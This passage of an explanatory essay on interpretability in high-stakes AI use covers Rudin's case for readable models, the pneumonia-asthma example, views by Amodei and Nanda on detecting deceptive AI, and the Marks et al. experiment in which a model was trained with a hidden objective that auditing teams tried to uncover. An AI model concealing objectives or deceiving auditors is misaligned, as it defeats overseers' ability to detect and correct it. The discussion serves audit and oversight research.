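Some researchers think high-stakes uses should require knowledge of a model's internals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read. She disputes London's fourth premise because simple models often perform as well as opaque ones on tables of meaningful data such as age and criminal record.

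*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a dangerous error that researchers found by reading a program. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The most accurate was a neural network, but a readable program trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The records showed this pattern because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The researchers decided not to use the network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and could have led doctors to send asthmatic patients home. London's defenders can answer that a trial of the network in practice would have revealed the problem, but some patients might have died in that trial.

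Nobody can build a readable model that does the work of a leading language model, so Rudin's rule would currently forbid using leading language models where the stakes are high. Amodei is less restrictive in his 2025 essay on interpretability. He considers it basically unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how such powerful systems work, and hopes that interpretability will eventually provide something like a brain scan that finds most serious problems.

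Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability tools will keep missing things and cannot prove that a model is free of deception, but that they are a useful addition to tests and monitoring. Anthropic used them this way in February, when exploratory interpretability was one of seven kinds of support for one of its four claims about misalignment.

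An imperfect tool can add a lot if it fails for different reasons than the other methods. Suppose behavioral tests miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and an interpretability audit misses it half the time. If the misses are independent, both methods miss it only 10% of the time. A second set of behavioral tests that misses the same models as the first adds nothing, even though each set is more accurate than the audit.

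One experiment suggests that auditors can find more when they have access to more than a model's behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The experiment does not isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams also learned a lot from the training data. A regulator could repeat such exercises with each new generation of models and rely on interpretability results for approval only to the extent that auditors find what the exercise's designers have hidden.
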